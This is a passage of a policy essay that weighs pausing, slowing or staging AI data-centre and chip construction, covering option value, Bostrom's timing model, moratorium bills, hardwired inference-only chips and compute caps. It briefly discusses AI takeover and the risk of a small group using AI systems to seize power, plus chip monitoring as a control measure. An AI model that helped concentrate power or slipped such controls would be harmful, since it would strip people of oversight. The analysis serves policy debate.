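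These experiments were tiny by current standards and tested only one design change. If other algorithms behave similarly, chips speed up progress both directly and by making good ideas more valuable. That would strengthen the case that an overhang is dangerous. It would also mean that limiting chips slows software progress, so Forethought's plan to freeze hardware and improve AI through algorithms might be slower than it sounds, but also less vulnerable to secret projects with few chips.

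### Both arguments lead to limits on hardware

Altman and Forethought start from nearly the same fact but recommend opposite policies. Altman assumes the stock of chips will grow and concludes that developers should not wait, while Forethought assumes a slowdown and concludes that governments should not let chips accumulate. Neither gives a reason to hold AI back while building data centres at full speed.

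Anyone who wants a pause therefore needs some limit on hardware as well. This could be a limit on chip purchases or a credible way to remove chips later, as in Plan A. A rule that only limits how companies use their chips leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Kokotajlo suggests, as a modest first step, that leading companies might use only 20% of their compute for research and training, down from perhaps half now, and the rest to serve customers. He expects this to slow progress by 25% to 50%, and the fivefold estimate gives a similar figure, 47%. But if a later government dropped the rule, research compute would rise 2.5-fold at once, without any new chips.

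Limiting the stock of chips before a pause is also more useful than limiting it during one. A country that freezes its stock today can add to it in a few years, and Kokotajlo agrees that this delay would help if a deal broke down, because everyone would have to build more before they could race at full speed. If the country waits until its stock has grown another hundredfold, it keeps everything it has already built, and the freeze only prevents further growth.

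## Can waiting also close off options?

A country that freezes its stock of chips can add to it later, but it may not recover everything it loses in the meantime. People will die of diseases that AI might have cured, rivals may pull ahead, and a freeze may last much longer than intended. Pindyck's work on pollution showed that restraint can also cause irreversible losses. How large they are for AI depends on what people delay and for how long.

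### A rule against irreversible loss can forbid delay too

The best-known rule for irreversible harm is the precautionary principle. One of its main versions is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", scientific doubt "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This rule is fairly weak. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't oblige governments to stop anything, and it covers only cost-effective measures. It applies naturally to the gas turbines that power some data centres, but applying it to the dangers of AI itself takes a further argument.

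Stronger versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A company might then have to show that every model trained in a new data centre would be safe before it could start building. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), calls such rules "literally paralyzing", because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A rule against irreversible loss would forbid both building the data centre, since its models might do permanent harm, and delaying it, since patients might die waiting for a treatment. People who think the rule clearly favours caution have usually considered only the risk of building.

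Sunstein has proposed narrower rules that avoid this problem. One, which he discusses in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), is to pay a premium to keep things as they are while new information arrives. This rule applies the idea of option value to law, so the premium should not exceed what the right to postpone is worth, which was 52 in the invented data-centre example.

The other rule, for catastrophes whose probability nobody knows, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein considers when regulators should follow it. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made most sense under three conditions: nobody can give reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option could have an unacceptable outcome. Sunstein doubts that the condition about gains holds for AI,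 because removing its worst risks would also mean losing extraordinary benefits for health, safety and income.

Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternative, and how much people would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option could yield anything from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. The least-bad rule favours the first, which makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal. A society that paid to remove every conceivable catastrophe might also have nothing left to spend on likelier harms. Sunstein notes that earlier writers applied the rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that these examples now look badly out of date. He still thinks strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe are reasonable when it would be unwise to let the activity continue while regulators learn more.

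A short delay in building AI infrastructure passes Sunstein's test much more easily than a ban. In the data-centre example, waiting a year avoids a possible loss of 300 and gives up at most 10 of a possible gain of 100, while never building gives up all 100. But reliable limits on training and releasing models might prevent the catastrophe without any limit on construction.

People can support precaution about AI without supporting limits on building. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that governments should act on catastrophic risks from AI before anyone can measure them precisely. Tokson thinks people can roughly estimate the risk by breaking it into steps: developers build AI far more capable than people, it turns out not to share human goals, and this leads to human extinction. For example, chances of 50%, 40% and 50%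 would multiply to 10%. But the law Tokson supports as a first step, California's proposed SB 1047, would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

### Lives lost while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed argument that delay could lead to more deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He takes a person-affecting view in the paper, which here means he counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

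In the simplest version of the model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of the bad outcome, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends on the very long lives. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

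That version compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the launch happens after t years, the expected number of years left is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces that risk. The first term is the life people have before the launch. The second is the life they have afterwards, if they survive both the wait and the launch. Rearranging Bostrom's solution gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

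(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The table applies the formula to several cases.

| | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at which to launch | 69% | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| Best delay if the risk today is 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Best delay if the risk today is 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
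| Best delay if the risk today is 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little when research is very slow. If a 50% risk falls by 1% of its value each year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people in the model die. When research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when the risk is high and falls at an intermediate rate.

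The model overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. But most people die late in life, so the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, the rule would be to launch when the risk reached about 6%, instead of 19%. This threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older.

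Bostrom tests several other assumptions. Discounting later years by 3% a year lowers the 19% to about 15%, which lengthens the wait. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, people should usually launch sooner. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Hurrying towards a pause

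Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work, instead of studying only weaker ones. He assumes progress will be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much slower after that. He therefore concludes that, under many assumptions about risk, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

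In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers can run tests that it passes or fails. The best plan is then to launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, so part of the pause's value is quasi-option value.

This advice gives some support to building infrastructure early, because more chips would bring the capability sooner and safety researchers could use them during the pause. But people would have to stop just when they had more compute than ever and a launch looked most profitable. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers will act on the results. If early construction makes them less willing to stop, it undermines the pause that was the reason for building early.

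Building early could do more harm than good even if it only slightly reduces willingness to pause. Suppose that building early brings the capability forward by two years, during which 1.5% of people would otherwise die, and that a pause would cut the risk from 50% to 20%. If a pause would otherwise be certain, building early is worse for people alive today once it lowers the chance of a pause below 96%. These figures are invented, but they show that two years of deaths can matter much less than whether a pause happens.

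Slowing construction would delay the launch of AI by less than the slowdown itself, since developers would keep improving their algorithms. By Cotra's estimate, growth in training compute accounted for a third to a half of Anthropic's earlier progress. At that rate, a year without new compute would delay AI by roughly four to six months, or somewhat longer if a shortage of chips also slowed research on algorithms. About 20 to 30 million people die worldwide in four to six months, but the delay would cause only the deaths that AI would have prevented.

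### Who counts, and who gets to choose?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticizes Bostrom's analysis for leaving out future generations, whose interests were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. He also objects that it looks mainly at how long and how well people live, though many care about other things, such as whether humanity survives. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

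Bostrom says explicitly that his paper leaves future generations for later work and does not by itself support any policy. Häggström finds this too convenient and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. The disclaimer does answer the charge that Bostrom has recommended a reckless launch, but it doesn't make his numbers useful to people who also care about what the paper leaves out, such as future generations.

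Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's model, people who care only about those alive today should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their remaining life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would be about 6%.

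Other critics question the assumption that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Medical research might slow ageing without it, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could make a much longer delay worthwhile. He models a sharp fall in deaths before the launch but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The model also does not account for how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest version, launching would therefore be the better choice even if it were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, because the average would be 56 years and the alternative is 40. Most people would reject such a launch, including many who care only about those alive today.

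Bostrom's argument is still a good reply to anyone who thinks delay has no downside. It is weaker support for any particular date, because the best date depends heavily on how fast safety research moves and on whose interests count.

Delay has another cost if AI systems already in use are dangerous, since a pause gives them longer to do harm. In Gan's model of a single developer, a pause of δ months adds

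w × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m

to the total danger, where w is the monthly danger from existing systems and m is the rate at which safety research reduces it. If research cuts the danger by 10% a month, a year's pause adds as much as about seven months at the starting level. The pause is worthwhile if research also makes later systems safer by more than this. If research achieves nothing, the pause only adds danger. This matters less for a limit on construction alone, because developers could replace a dangerous model with a safer one on the chips they already have.

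### If a rival builds anyway

A country that holds back may suffer the same catastrophe if another country goes ahead. The data-centre example can include this possibility. As before, building now is worth 20, and waiting a year for the truth is worth 72. Now suppose that if AI turns out badly, a rival causes the same loss of 300 with probability q while this country waits. The bad case has a probability of 0.2, so waiting is worth

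72 − 0.2 × 300 × q = 72 − 60q

Building now is better only if q exceeds 52/60, or about 87%. Even if the rival is certain to cause the loss, building now is worth only 8 more than waiting, because it just brings the benefits forward by a year.

The threshold is lower if taking part brings influence. Suppose the country, by building too, could persuade its rival to adopt safeguards that cut the loss from 300 to 200. Building is then worth 20 + 20q and is the better choice when q is above 65%. So the argument for keeping up with a rival depends heavily on what the country would do with its influence. A country that built in the same way as its rival would gain little by taking part.

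The original figures also show what happens when two countries face the same choice and each assumes that the other would cause the loss by building. The table shows the value for one country, counting a shared catastrophe only once.

| | The other country waits | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country waits | 72 | 12 |
| This country builds | 20 | 20 |

Each country does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait, and by building if it expects the other to build. Both could therefore end up building even though each would prefer that both wait. An agreement to wait would be fairly easy to keep, because neither country gains by breaking it if it trusts the other to keep it. It would be much harder to keep if building alone were worth more than 72, for example because the first country to develop superintelligence would dominate the rest.

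Bostrom wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead was only a few months. In Gan's paper on agreements, a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after about 12 months, whether the period of fastest progress lasts 18 months or 36. That result is more an assumption than a finding, because Gan sets up the model so that the follower starts six months behind and catches up in 12.

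A lead in infrastructure may last longer than a lead in models. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's compute in 2030 and China has 8%. If the United States then stopped adding compute, China would have to increase its own tenfold to catch up. That would take about 17 months at fivefold growth a year, the fastest rate in the scenario, or a little over three years if China's compute doubled every year. These shares come from a scenario, and China could also gain ground through better algorithms. Still, with a tenfold lead in compute, the United States could probably slow construction for a while without losing that lead, even if it could not safely stop improving its models for as long.

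American companies might respond to limits at home by building abroad, perhaps in the Gulf, where Amazon already has data centres. Moving a data centre solves the problem for people worried about a town's water or electricity bills, but it doesn't reduce the world's total compute and may make things worse if the new host is less careful.

But relocation doesn't necessarily add to the world's compute. Chips are in short supply and come from a few factories, so a data centre in the Gulf would often use chips that would otherwise have gone to Ohio. A ban on sites would then change who controls the chips more than how many there are. A limit on chip production would be harder to escape by moving, because the most advanced factories, wherever they are, depend on ASML's machines.

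Principle 14 of the Rio Declaration addresses a similar problem by calling on states to work together to discourage or prevent the relocation of activities that cause severe environmental damage. It contains no means of enforcement, and a country that expected to gain from hosting AI data centres would have little reason to cooperate.

### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Bostrom fears that a pause meant to be brief might effectively become a ban. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Whoever was in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, because by the time they grew old, others with the same reasons to wait would have replaced them.

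The danger of a halt lasting too long depends on who imposes it. A company that pauses alone has to decide again when a competitor catches up. A government can make a halt last longer, and Bostrom thinks this is more likely if the halt comes from a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. A strictly enforced global ban could last longest, because no country would be free to continue developing AI.

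A halt can also be hard to end if several conditions must be met first. The moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed has five broad conditions, including ones on AI safety and electricity prices. If the government had an 80% chance of meeting each one within ten years, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of meeting them all.

Restrictions on technology have varied in how long they last. Austria's reactor at Zwentendorf never opened, but the naval limits of 1922 lasted less than 15 years. An international halt needs several governments to keep agreeing, and any powerful one can end it. A lasting ban is therefore more plausible within one country than across the world, unless governments create an authority strong enough to enforce it on everyone.

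In the data-centre example, suppose there is a probability z that the halt never ends, even if the news after a year is good. Waiting is then worth 72 × (1 − z), which is more than the 20 from building now unless z is above 72%. If the probability of the bad outcome is 5% instead of 20%, building now is worth 80, and waiting is worth 85.5 if the halt is sure to end. A 7% chance of a permanent halt then makes building now the better choice. So people who are fairly confident in AI have good reason to oppose even a short halt if they don't trust it to end.

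The risk also varies between kinds of infrastructure. If a government stopped approving new data centres for two years, builders could resume quickly, because they would still have other work. Chip factories are much harder to restart, so closing them for two years could do lasting damage even if the government lifted the halt on time.

### Who would control the chips?

Whoever enforces a halt needs the power to find chips and stop people from using them, and could misuse it. Bostrom warns that strict enforcement could push the world towards totalitarian rule. He also worries that national security exemptions might move AI work from companies to armed forces. The public would then know less about it, and a small group might use AI to seize power. Rulers normally depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems might be impossible to remove,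 so this loss of options could be at least as permanent as any caused by building AI infrastructure.

Unrestricted building concentrates power, but a freeze on construction might also do so by keeping newcomers from competing with the few companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. People who fear concentrated control therefore have reason to ask who would hold the existing chips under any proposed limit, and whether courts or voters could overrule those holders.

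Limits on construction would probably require less surveillance than limits on use, because large data centres and new chips are fairly easy to trace. To control what people do with chips they already own, a government would have to monitor the owners or their computers. Such monitoring becomes more intrusive as chips spread. If governments are likely to want some control eventually, starting while most chips are in large data centres could threaten freedom less than waiting. But if they would never have needed control, even light surveillance is an intrusion with no benefit.

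### Which losses can people make good later?

The losses from building and from waiting differ in how repairable they are. Sunstein treats a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore what people had before, or if the available remedies are not enough. Money is the easiest loss to repair. A government that stops a half-finished data centre can compensate the company, as Germany compensated the owners of its nuclear plants. Compensation doesn't recover the money for society as a whole, but it keeps any single group from bearing the loss alone.

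Late benefits are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible losses. If a cure arrives five years late, later patients still get it, so society recovers most of what it lost, but those who died in the meantime recover nothing. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be irreparable for all of them and would also prevent future generations from existing. A less severe disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild, and governments can partly compensate for some harms from AI, such as lost jobs.

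People of different ages therefore have different interests in waiting. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone who expects to live another 70 years should want to wait 14 years, until the risk is 11%. Many older people also care about their grandchildren, and many younger people about their parents, so what they want may differ less than these figures do.

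Governments could reduce the permanent losses from waiting by giving medical research priority on existing chips. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI might bring medical breakthroughs without full superintelligence, though he expects clinical trials to slow their effect on death rates. This research could continue under a limit on new construction, but not if governments ordered existing chips to be switched off.

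## Should construction be stopped, slowed or made easier to undo?

Proposals for limiting AI infrastructure range from a national ban on new data centres to small changes in building contracts. The theory of irreversible decisions suggests that a good limit keeps open an option that people would otherwise lose, lasts while they are learning something useful, and is easy to lift if what they learn is reassuring. Most proposals meet only one or two of these criteria.

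### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

The best-known proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop anyone in the United States from building or upgrading an AI data centre from the day it became law, and would also halt work on half-built sites.

A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid to cool individual components. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the definition by dividing a campus into small plots. The 20-megawatt rule applies regardless of what the computers are for, so it would probably cover a large scientific supercomputer too.

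The ban on upgrading could matter more than the ban on building, because owners replace their chips about every five years. The bill is unclear about whether installing newer chips counts as an upgrade. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so regulators could decide that it does. If they did, and purchases had been doubling every year, compute in American data centres would fall by about half in four years. If newer chips don't count, companies could keep adding compute at every existing site.

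The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met three groups of conditions:

- The federal government reviews AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
- Later data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

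Product review is the only condition for ending the moratorium that concerns the safety of AI systems, and it covers only products that companies are about to release. A company could pass every review and still use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, which is the step that people who fear an intelligence explosion most want to control. The moratorium would also continue, even with an excellent safety law in place, if Congress couldn't agree about union jobs.

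Sanders defends the bill partly as a way to gain time. In his Senate office's announcement, he describes Congress as "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. Existing data centres could keep running under the bill, so people would still learn from the use of AI as well as from research. But the bill does little to organise that learning. It requires the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances, but the reports don't have to include the number of chips, their computing power or the models trained on them.

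Even after Congress had met the conditions, the moratorium would continue until a law expressly ended it. This clause would prevent companies from ending the moratorium by persuading a court that existing laws are already good enough. It couldn't bind Congress, which could repeal the whole act without meeting any of the conditions. But if Congress deadlocked, the moratorium would continue.

By contrast, a pause with a fixed end date expires if nobody acts. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. In the invented data-centre example, suppose a year's wait reveals whether AI is safe, but Congress then deadlocks. Under a moratorium nobody builds, even if AI is safe, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 90 = 72. Under a pause companies build, even if AI is dangerous, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 270 = 54. The pause is the better default on these figures, but the moratorium is better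 once the probability that AI is dangerous exceeds 25%, which is also the point at which building without more information stops being worthwhile on average. So a moratorium suits people who already think AI is too dangerous to build on present knowledge, while a pause is better for those who only want a chance to learn more.

The bill also bans exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could meet that test at first, since the United States itself has no such laws. The ban addresses the objection that companies would build in the Gulf instead, although it wouldn't affect chips that China makes for itself. If regulators also treated new chips as upgrades, American designers would have almost no legal customers for AI chips. Packaging plants and memory factories might then close, which would be much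 harder to reverse than a pause in construction.

### Critics, supporters and the bill's prospects

Economist Matt Hasan, quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), calls a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" to a real problem and would rather make developers pay for the power supplies they need. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, stress the need to hold companies accountable. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* attacks the moratorium bill from the left, arguing that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop. It calls for democratic control over how AI develops.

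Supporters reply that they want the halt in order to get oversight. *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (Food & Water Watch, 2026) calls for a halt to new data centres only until a regulatory framework addresses their harms. This is a fair reply to Brookings if a halt makes Congress more likely to legislate. It might, because companies that want to build would have a strong reason to support a law that let them. But there is good reason to take Jacobin's objection seriously, because companies that already own most of the compute would have less reason to hurry. The halt would protect them from new competitors and let them charge more.

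A moratorium with exemptions would avoid some of these problems. Newsweek reports that Senator Raphael Warnock has proposed one in Georgia that would exempt projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute and don't involve secret deals. A developer who met these conditions could build without waiting for a new law. But none of the conditions concerns what AI can do.

The federal bill has made little formal progress. Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists only the bills' referral to committees. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House energy committee was about to vote on data-centre legislation that did not include a moratorium.

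The midterm elections improved its chances. Democrats won the House, and Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on that committee, had threatened a national moratorium if they did (Siegel (2026), *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards (2026)) cites an analysis that found the strongest supporters of faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Two weeks after the vote, several House Democrats and members-elect urged Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican (2026), *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a moratorium.

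The bill remains unlikely to become law soon. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration promotes data centres, could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Stopping at the source

A ban on data centres leaves the chip factories running, so Krueger thinks governments should target the chips. Under the "hardwired pause" that Krueger and a team of researchers proposed in November 2026, factories would switch from making chips that can train AI to making "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Governments would also replace the existing chips. Someone who stole or smuggled an inference-only chip would get a model that governments had approved, but couldn't train a better one with it.

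One way to make an inference-only chip is to build a model's weights into the circuits. An ordinary AI chip loads the weights from memory, so its owner can change them or load another model. The company Taalas has made a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the chip produces almost 17,000 tokens a second on about 200 watts, roughly 48 times as fast as Nvidia's chips. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas. Companies want these chips for their speed, so inference-only chips might spread without any treaty.

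However, Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and its weights take up less than a fiftieth of the space that the best openly available models need. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a newer method that could make built-in weights economical for models of modern size. It also notes that building in the weights removes only part of the cost of running a model, because the chip still has to move the data it generates as it works.

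Built-in weights would be a strong barrier to training, but an approved model could still help with research into better algorithms, which people could use as soon as they had training chips again. Nexithon Technologies notes that owners can adjust the Taalas chip with a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, so an approved model might not behave exactly as it did when governments approved it.

The plan would also create a new kind of irreversible infrastructure. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a model after factories had built it into millions of chips, an adapter might not fix it, and governments would then have to replace the chips. So they would need to be unusually sure of a model before approving it. But the factories would keep their staff and suppliers, so they could go back to making training chips if people decided to resume training.

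Krueger has also proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, including the most advanced factories. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back missing chips, perhaps at well above their value. They might also have to watch the people who know how to make advanced chips. Krueger argues that phones and laptops would suffer little because they have barely improved in recent years. But no single employee at TSMC knows how to make the most advanced chips, and the team that shares this knowledge may be impossible to reassemble once it has broken up.

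Krueger sees this as an advantage because it stops a later government from resuming quickly, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to wait a few years for better information. Dismantling makes sense mainly for people who expect to want a halt lasting decades, or who think no government could control the chips for long.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a less destructive international agreement that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until countries had adequate safeguards. Article VII of the related *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty explains that governments can prevent large-scale training either by ensuring nobody has the chips or by monitoring how people use them. Monitoring lets the chips stay in use, much as nuclear inspections let countries without nuclear weapons keep nuclear facilities for peaceful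 purposes.

Connecting the chips with slow cables would make monitoring easier, because training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections than running a model does. This measure is cheap and easy to reverse, but someone trying to cheat could also reverse it, and new training methods might work over slow connections.

The halts differ most in what people would need in order to resume AI development.

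| Proposal | Existing chips | What people would need to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Keep running and training models | A new law, then time to build |
| MIRI agreement | Run permitted work under inspection | Agreement among governments |
| Hardwired pause | Governments replace them | New training chips from factories that still work |
| Dismantling the supply chain | Governments buy and destroy them | New factories, trained staff and suppliers |

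The bill would barely restrain training on existing chips, while the MIRI agreement would restrain it and could still be reversed quickly. But the agreement would require constant inspection and the cooperation of rival governments. Governments may also have to restrict algorithmic progress as well as access to chips, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes. Restricting algorithmic progress passes the option test very well in theory, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, but in practice it means policing ideas, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

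### Slowing construction with a yearly cap

Some opponents of a halt think AI would not recover from one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. The telecoms crash gives this some support, because funding took years to return. But AI companies could still sell access to existing models during a halt, which would help them keep investors. The argument is also much weaker against a slowdown, which would leave some investment in place.

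Slowing down, or "pacing", means adjusting the speed of AI development to how well people are coping with it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

One fairly simple version would cap how much new compute companies can buy each year. No government appears to have such a cap. The table extends the earlier example, in which chips last five years and purchases of compute had been doubling every year. It shows the total stock compared with the stock when the cap began.

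| Yearly purchases allowed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Same as last year | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Half of last year's | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| A quarter of last year's | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 0.6 times |

Capping annual construction at last year's level would feel strict to companies used to doubling, but total compute would still more than double before levelling off. Capping it at a quarter of that level would keep total compute roughly flat for four years before it shrank.

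A yearly cap on chips is easy to reverse because factories would keep working, and a regulator could raise the cap the next year if the news was good. It is in effect an adaptive speed limit on chips instead of on AI itself. A yearly cap would work less well for buildings, which need approval years before they open.

If a cap on chip supply set each company's allowance according to its past purchases, it would protect the companies that already own the most chips. An auction would give newcomers a chance, although the richest bidders might still win most of the supply.

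### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls pausing AI infeasible and undesirable but supports slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that after a company develops a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

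The waiting period restricts how a company uses its chips for internal research. It does not limit products or the buying and building of chips. The Sanders bill does almost the opposite, since it would require companies to get approval before releasing a product but would let them use it internally.

The delay would be fairly short, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If each new model made research 25% faster than the last, 60 days' work with the old model would achieve as much as 48 days with the new one, so each 60-day wait would directly delay research by only 12 days. These delays also add up, because a later model arrives late and is then held back as well.

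The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
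| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on the share of compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a similar result for superintelligence. But it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is not independent evidence. The estimates are also very uncertain, and Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait are based on the generous assumption that the rule would apply to every small improvement.

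Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants frontier AI development to stop, and compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of models stood between today's systems and the most dangerous ones, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days.

The criticism is right about the length of the delay, but a waiting period does well on the other tests. It gives evaluators time to study the actual model instead of guessing about it, and it ends without any further decision. But this also means that troubling findings have no effect unless someone has the power to extend the wait. Amodei would give an agency that power, and would let the government block dangerous training or internal use.

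The 15% cap would provide more time. It would begin in January 2027, and independent auditors would check how companies divide their compute. In an illustrative disclosure from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. It would have to cut that share by about three-quarters, but could return to its old level at once if the rule ended. Larsen and Dean admit that the extra year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

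Limits in a single country could help its rivals, but perhaps less than critics expect. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. This effect weakens as China's own research improves.

A company could also pause on its own. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a plan in which a leading company stops training more capable models and moves its staff to safety research and products. The plan is designed to be reversible, so the company resumes training if others don't follow. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and Irving acknowledges that companies rarely act on such evidence.

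### Building in stages

None of these slowdowns makes a data centre easier to undo. Different permits, contracts and power supplies could, but the changes proposed so far are mostly meant to protect households or investors.

A town can approve a data centre all at once or in stages. In the invented example, suppose the owners build half of it now and decide on the rest a year later. The first half is worth 10. If running it reveals whether AI is dangerous, the second half is worth 36, so the whole plan is worth 46. Building everything now is worth 20, and waiting without learning whether AI is dangerous is worth 18. But if the owners would learn this even without building the first half, waiting is worth 72, and building in stages is better than building everything now but worse than waiting.

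Staged permits are most useful when people learn about AI by using it. Each stage would have to include a period of use, since people learn little about AI from construction alone. A town council is badly placed to judge the resulting evidence, so a national regulator could set the conditions for each stage and leave noise, water and land use to the town.

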